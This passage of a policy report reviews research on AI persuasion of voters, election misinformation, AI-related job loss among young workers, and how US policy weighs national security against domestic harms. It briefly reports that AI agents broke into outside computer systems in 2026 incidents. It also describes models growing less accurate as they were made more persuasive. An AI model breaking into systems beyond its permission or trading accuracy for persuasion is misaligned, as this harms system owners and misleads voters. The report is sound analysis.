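Misinformation is false or misleading information, called disinformation when someone spreads it on purpose. AI could add to it by making convincing fakes cheaper, giving wrong answers, or arguing with millions of voters individually. The third has the best experimental evidence.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The researchers covered 707 issues and compared the results with those of a control group. They also used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

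Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added very little. The best prompts told the model to use many facts, but the more persuasive a model became in this way, the less accurate it tended to be. The most persuasive combination shifted people's views by about 16 points on average, and roughly three in ten of its claims were inaccurate. About two-fifths of the effect remained a month later among the people the researchers contacted again.

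Persuasion training also made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Laws aimed at frontier models can miss small models like this one, which used less than a hundredth of the computing power at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

Chatbots change voters' minds less about candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The shifts were about 10 points in Canada and Poland, perhaps because people there had heard fewer arguments about the candidates beforehand.

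### From persuasion to votes

These experiments measure the effect of chatbots on people who have agreed to talk politics with them, usually for payment and for several minutes. A real campaign has to get people to do that. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, estimated that an AI campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, against about $100 for ordinary methods. That is a modest saving, and they found that ordinary campaigning is still much easier to expand. Most people who move slightly towards a candidate also still vote against her, so a four-point shift on an attitude scale does not mean a shift of four percent of votes.

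Evidence from actual elections is more limited. The News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 election and found that about 6% used generative AI. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that half of its cases weren't meant to deceive anyone, and that people could have made many of the rest cheaply without AI. Neither study measured whether the content convinced anyone, and AI tools have improved a great deal since.

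The midterm elections of November 2026 don't yet settle whether AI changes votes, and the Democrats' victory isn't evidence either way. To show that AI changed votes, researchers would have to compare people who encountered AI content with similar people who didn't. They would need turnout records and large post-election surveys, which usually take months to appear, and data on who saw what, which the companies hold. A count of fake videos from the campaign would show only that campaigns and pranksters used the tools, which is not in dispute.

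Ordinary errors may matter more than deliberate campaigns. In a test published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources. But when Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,858 people in Britain to research political issues with a chatbot or a search engine, both groups' knowledge improved by about the same amount (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025).

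### Who can act on misinformation

The First Amendment protects most false political speech, so no American body has general authority over misinformation, and few people would want one controlled by a president who leads a party. Existing powers are narrow. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that the ban on unsolicited robocalls covers AI voices, and it fined a consultant $6 million for calls that imitated Biden. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules on AI in September 2024, though it said an existing ban on impersonating opponents still applied. It lost its quorum in May 2025 and could not bring cases for at least the rest of that year.

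More than half of US states have laws on political deepfakes, but some are vulnerable to legal challenge. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields online platforms and the other because it restricted too much speech.

The executive has meanwhile reduced its own role. In early 2025 the Trump administration closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation, and halted similar work at the cybersecurity agency. In its Action Plan, the administration also told NIST, the government's standards institute, to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidelines on AI risk. Officials say earlier efforts led to censorship of lawful speech. Censorship is a serious objection to asking platforms to delete posts, but a poor reason to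 stop watching for foreign operations, because warning the public about them doesn't silence anyone.

### Exposure, hiring and job loss

People who predict mass unemployment and people who see no effect are often measuring different things. Suppose a company employs 100 junior programmers, and each year 20 leave and 20 join. If AI can do half of their tasks, their *exposure* is 50%, whatever the company does with AI. If the company hires only 10 people next year, its *hiring* has fallen by half and its junior staff by 10%, although it has dismissed nobody. The *net job loss* is zero if the 10 people it didn't hire find similar work elsewhere, and 10 if none of them do.

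The best-known evidence of harm concerns the middle measure. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Between late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations grew. After adjusting for other changes at each company, they estimated a 13% fall for young workers relative to less exposed occupations. A November 2025 update with more recent data raised the estimate to 16%.

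The pattern suggests that AI may have contributed to the job losses. Employment fell among young workers in fields where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, such as software and customer service, but not where it mostly assists them. Companies employed fewer young workers rather than lowering their pay. Another study, by Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Mahdi Hosseini at Harvard, used job records from about 285,000 American companies and found that those adopting generative AI reduced junior staff mainly by hiring fewer people.

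But neither study is an experiment. Technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates then rose sharply. Comparing workers within the same company removes the effect of a shock that hits all its staff equally, but it doesn't help if companies under pressure always cut beginners first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found much the same result when they excluded technology companies, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

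### Studies that find little effect

Three groups of economists have looked for wider job losses and mostly not found them. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) combined records of how people use Anthropic's Claude with government surveys of workers. They found no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI since late 2022, and calculated that a rise from 3% to 6% would have shown up in the data. They also found that young people were about 14% less likely to start jobs in exposed occupations than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Both work for Anthropic, which has an interest in the results, but the finding on young workers does not favor the company.

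*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% said AI had not affected their company's employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives know their own plans, but many may not notice when a manager leaves a post unfilled.

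*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. It ruled out average effects of more than about 2% on either. Danish employers may behave differently from American ones, and the study followed people who already had jobs, so it would largely miss people who never got one.

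These results can be consistent with each other. If young workers in exposed occupations make up 3% of the workforce, and their employment falls by 16% with none of them finding other work, total employment falls by about half a percent. That is easy to miss in national figures but still very bad for the people affected. The most reasonable reading is that AI has probably made it harder for beginners to enter some professions but has not yet caused large net job losses. All of this evidence predates the models of late 2026, which can often finish a day of skilled work alone, so it is a poor guide to the next few years.

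### Who can act on job loss

No American agency can stop an employer from replacing staff with software. Federal law requires most companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to say whether AI was a reason. Mills reports that Connecticut employers have had to disclose this in those notices since October 2026. New York State added a similar question in March 2025, and no employer named AI in the first few months. Companies have reasons to understate or overstate AI's role, since blaming it may anger staff and impress investors.

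Layoff notices also miss the effect with the best evidence, reduced hiring of graduates, because companies don't have to report that they hired fewer people. The Labor Department, which the Action Plan asked to study AI's effects on work, could learn more by adding questions to its regular surveys of employers. Paying for retraining or longer unemployment benefits on a large scale would take an act of Congress.

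### The three harms compared

| | Size of the harm | Strength of the evidence | Who can act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias in hiring** | Gaps of 1 to 3 points in the chance of being hired in one large audit; the direction varies between tests | Strong for models in tests, weak for the tools employers use | Courts in private suits; the EEOC, which has stopped pursuing disparate impact; some states and cities | Few employers have to test their tools, and officials seldom check those that do |
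| **Misinformation** | Up to about 16 points on a 100-point scale after a conversation; effect on votes unknown | Strong for the ability to persuade, weak for effects on elections | States, the FCC and the FEC, all within narrow limits | Outsiders can't see who encountered what |
| **Job loss** | 16% relative fall in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations; little sign of net losses | Fairly strong for the fall, disputed for its cause | Congress; the Labor Department and states for collecting data | Nobody records the jobs that companies stop offering |

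## How each side weighs national security against harms at home

The federal government has cut back its work on biased software and misinformation and begun testing frontier models more closely for hacking ability. Supporters think this ranks the dangers sensibly, while critics say it neglects people whom AI is already harming.

### What official texts include and leave out

In one sentence of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Organisations use this framework voluntarily to find and reduce risks. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency spent 18 months developing it with more than 240 companies, universities, campaign groups and public bodies.

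*Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, although NIST's 2024 companion guide on generative AI discusses it. The framework does ask organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity and inclusion when managing AI risks. Deleting that passage would change little about how a company tests a hiring tool. Dropping fairness as well, which NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) lists among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, would matter much more, but the plan doesn't explicitly ask for that. In August 2026, more than a year after the instruction, NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress.

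State laws can give such a voluntary document legal effect. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows the latest version of the companion guide. If NIST makes the same edits to that guide, it could change what a company must do to qualify for this protection.

A defender can say that an elected president is entitled to remove contested political language from a government guide, and that companies can still test for bias. The plan also deals with more dangers than critics sometimes suggest. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because it was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from the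 technology's wide use across society.

| Risk in the 2026 report | Evidence up to December 2025 | What the Action Plan proposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious use:** scams, blackmail and sexual images | Well documented, but with little data on how common they are | Help for courts that face fabricated evidence |
| **Malicious use:** influence and manipulation | As persuasive as human writing in experiments; not yet widespread | Tests of Chinese models for Communist Party talking points |
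| **Malicious use:** cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Tests of frontier models |
| **Malicious use:** biological and chemical weapons | Several developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices | Tests of frontier models; screening of DNA orders |
| **Malfunctions:** unreliable answers and actions | Common, and too frequent for many high-stakes uses | Research on robustness and evaluation |
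| **Malfunctions:** loss of control | Beyond the ability of systems at the time | Research on controlling and understanding AI |
| **Systemic:** jobs | No effect on total employment; weaker demand for beginners in some occupations | A research hub and retraining |
| **Systemic:** human autonomy | Early signs that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking | No specific measure |

The evidence on loss of control predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

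Order 14409 is much narrower than the plan, because its pre-release review covers only hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes the shift from safety to security and compares the order's treatment of advanced models with controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers. It also mentions the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of some models before deployment. Congress could therefore require a pre-release review to look for discrimination too.

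Other federal work still takes a broader view. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report based on a meeting of more than 400 people. It counts both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as AI incidents.

The international report has narrowed its list of subjects, as the Trump administration has. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and the 2026 edition leaves them out. Bengio and colleagues explain that they wanted to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI and complement other bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel. Leaving a subject to another body is reasonable if that body takes it up, but the White House named no other body to take over the subjects it told NIST to remove.

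### Sorting policies by theme

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, tried to measure what AI policies emphasise. They chose five themes: national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. For each they wrote a rubric, which is a weighted list of topics. These are the two that matter most here:

| National security | Safety and security |
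|---|---|
| Military uses: 20% | Testing and evaluation: 25% |
| Critical infrastructure: 20% | Incident reporting: 15% |
| Export controls: 15% | Cybersecurity: 15% |
| Foreign influence and espionage: 15% | Human oversight: 15% |
| Cyber defence: 15% | Whistleblower protection: 10% |
| Coordination among agencies and allies: 15% | Outside audits: 10% |
| | Physical and individual safety: 10% |

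The researchers interviewed 24 experts and assembled 91 model policies to develop the method. Their software cut each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words and measured how close each passage's meaning was to each topic's definition. A policy's score for a topic came from the passage closest to that topic's definition.

They then applied the method to 883 American documents from AGORA's archive and labelled each by its highest-scoring theme. They also had two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, sort the same documents. The method and both models put broadly similar numbers of documents under antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but their labels differed on which documents were about national security and which were about safety.

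The main reason is that both rubrics include cybersecurity. The national-security rubric is meant to cover attacks by foreign states, and the safety rubric is meant to cover ordinary flaws and accidents, but many policies don't say who the attacker might be. Even the 20 policies that the researchers had chosen as models of safety policy averaged slightly higher on national security (54.7 out of 100) than on safety (53.3).

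Carvão and colleagues regard this overlap as a finding about AI policy. They are partly right, since an attack on a hospital's computers threatens both the country and the patients. But they also created some of the overlap by putting cybersecurity in both rubrics. The software measures which topics a text discusses and doesn't distinguish rules from exemptions. The EU's AI Act, for example, scores 52.9 on national security, although it excludes systems used solely for that purpose.

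Using the rubrics also means taking a position on the dispute. They classify disinformation mainly under national security, jobs under industrial policy and biased decisions under civil rights, so none of the three counts as a matter of safety. Another researcher could reasonably classify all three as public safety and get a very different tally. Counting documents this way therefore can't show whether the government neglects harms at home.

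### Why security might come first

People need security before they can enjoy most other goods. A government that can't keep a hostile state out of its power grid will struggle to run fair elections or protect workers. In his 1980 book *Basic Rights*, the philosopher Henry Shue called physical security a basic right because nobody can fully enjoy any other right without it.

Applied to AI, the argument includes the further claim that security depends on staying ahead. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal, quotes a bipartisan commission's 2021 conclusion that whoever first turns AI advances into applications "will have the advantage". Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to ORF Middle East, a think tank.

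The federal government also has a practical reason to concentrate on security. People can sue employers who unfairly reject them, and states can pass their own employment laws, but neither can deter a foreign intelligence service.

However, needing some security doesn't make every additional security measure more important than other goals, just as needing food doesn't mean a well-fed person should spend all their money on more of it. Shue also counted subsistence as a basic right, for the same reason as security, so his argument would support protecting people who lose their livelihoods to AI. The security-first view is most convincing for disasters that would leave a country unable to recover or govern itself.

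### Why present harms might come first

The opposing view is that officials should first address harms already happening to identifiable people. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed. The dilemma is less severe for a harm that has already appeared, because officials can measure it and see whether a rule reduces it. They can't easily tell whether a review prevented a disaster.

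People also feel more sympathy for identifiable victims, but sympathy isn't always a good guide to policy. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that strangers will send money to save one sick girl but resist a tax that would prevent several deaths in hospitals. The people who would die in a future cyberattack are as real as today's job applicants, even though nobody can name them yet. A better reason to prioritize victims of discrimination is that someone has wronged them and they are owed a remedy.

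Some threats to national security are better established than some harms at home. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, while large net job losses remain a forecast. Anyone who wants to address proven harms first would therefore rank some cyberattacks above mass unemployment.

### Whether the choice is false

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) reject the idea that regulation weakens the United States against China. They argue that relying on a few dominant, lightly regulated companies is itself a security risk. They propose publicly owned data centres and models, and rules for private AI companies like those for public utilities. In their view, AI that protects privacy and civil rights would strengthen American democracy and give other countries a model to follow.

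Some harms are both threats to national security and harms at home. A foreign government that spreads fake videos before an election is attacking the country by misleading its voters. A cyberattack on a hospital can be an act of foreign aggression and harm patients just as any other breakdown would. In these cases, the same defences protect both national security and the public.

The link between job loss and security is more speculative. *Importing Political Polarization?*, a 2020 study by the economist David Autor and colleagues, found that American districts facing more competition from Chinese imports tended to replace moderate members of Congress with more extreme ones. This is evidence that economic shocks can change politics, but not that they cause unrest that could threaten the state.

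The overlap also leaves out many people. Rejecting a qualified applicant because of her race is wrong even if no foreign power benefits. If advocates defend civil rights mainly as a contribution to national security, they will have little to say when a security official replies that a particular injustice doesn't affect security. They may also encourage officials to treat protests by unemployed workers as a security threat. The false-choice argument is a good reason to fund shared defences, but officials still have to set priorities.

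### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what the ranking depends on. All the figures in it are invented.

Suppose a security disaster involving AI would cost $500 billion, and that reviewing models before release would cut its yearly chance by a fifth. Suppose also that AI causes $20 billion of harm at home every year, and that oversight would prevent a tenth of it. Oversight then saves $2 billion a year. The expected saving from review depends on how likely the disaster is:

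| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected yearly loss | Saved by review | Saved by oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 2% | $10 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 3% | $15 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion |

Oversight saves more at 1%, review saves more at 3%, and they are equal at 2%. The general rule for the break-even point is:

break-even chance = (yearly harm at home × share prevented) ÷ (cost of disaster × share prevented)

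Here that is (20 × 0.1) ÷ (500 × 0.2), or 0.02.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the danger comes from foreign or open models that the review doesn't cover, the review may cut the total chance of disaster by only a tenth, and the break-even point doubles to 4%. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the break-even point falls to 0.2%. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%, so two careful people could use the same method and reach opposite conclusions.

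An official can settle the argument by saying that, according to secret intelligence, the chance is 3%, which gives the executive a great deal of influence over the answer. Congressional committees with access to the intelligence could ask how officials arrived at that figure.

People won't quickly learn from experience that an estimate is wrong, either. If the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, there is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without one, even if nobody reviews anything. Voters could easily conclude that a useful review had been a waste of money, or that a useless one had worked.

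### What the calculation omits

The calculation treats every dollar of loss as equal, whoever bears it. If everyone in the United States shared the $20 billion loss equally, each person would lose about $60 a year. If it fell on 200,000 people, each would lose $100,000. Most people would consider the second case much worse, and worse still if the losses fell mainly on a group that already faced discrimination.

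It also leaves out whether anyone can undo the damage. A country can rebuild after an expensive cyberattack, but it can't recall a stolen model or an engineered virus that is already spreading. This is a good reason to spend more on preventing such disasters than their expected cost alone suggests. But some harms at home also last a long time. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in a 2012 study that Canadian men who graduated during a recession earned less for about ten years. If AI is closing off first jobs, later economic growth may not fully compensate the people who missed them.

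Some losses have no accepted dollar value. The US Transportation Department values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so $500 billion corresponds to somewhat under 40,000 deaths, but no similar figure exists for rejecting someone because of their race or secretly watching a citizen who has done nothing wrong. An economist could count the wages lost to discrimination, but paying them wouldn't give an employer the right to discriminate. Rights can still give way in some emergencies. American courts then ask whether the government has a compelling reason and whether a milder measure would do, rather than which option saves more money.

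Finally, the calculation compares the two measures as if the government could afford only one. If each costs less than it saves, the government should do both. The two measures also use mostly different people and budgets, so cutting one would do little to expand the other. The NSA's specialists test models for hacking ability, while the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for checking how banks use AI, including in credit decisions.

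National security and harms at home compete more directly for staff and time within a single organisation. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would not be "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". The institute has a limited number of skilled testers, and the change may have let them do better work on security. Congress's time is also limited, and a small company may have only one lawyer to handle rules on both security and domestic harms.

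Several of the American decisions that critics object to freed few resources for security. Deleting references from NIST's risk framework takes staff time, and stopping bias tests doesn't make a company harder to hack. These decisions need a justification other than security, such as the administration's view that earlier policies led to censorship or unfair preferences.
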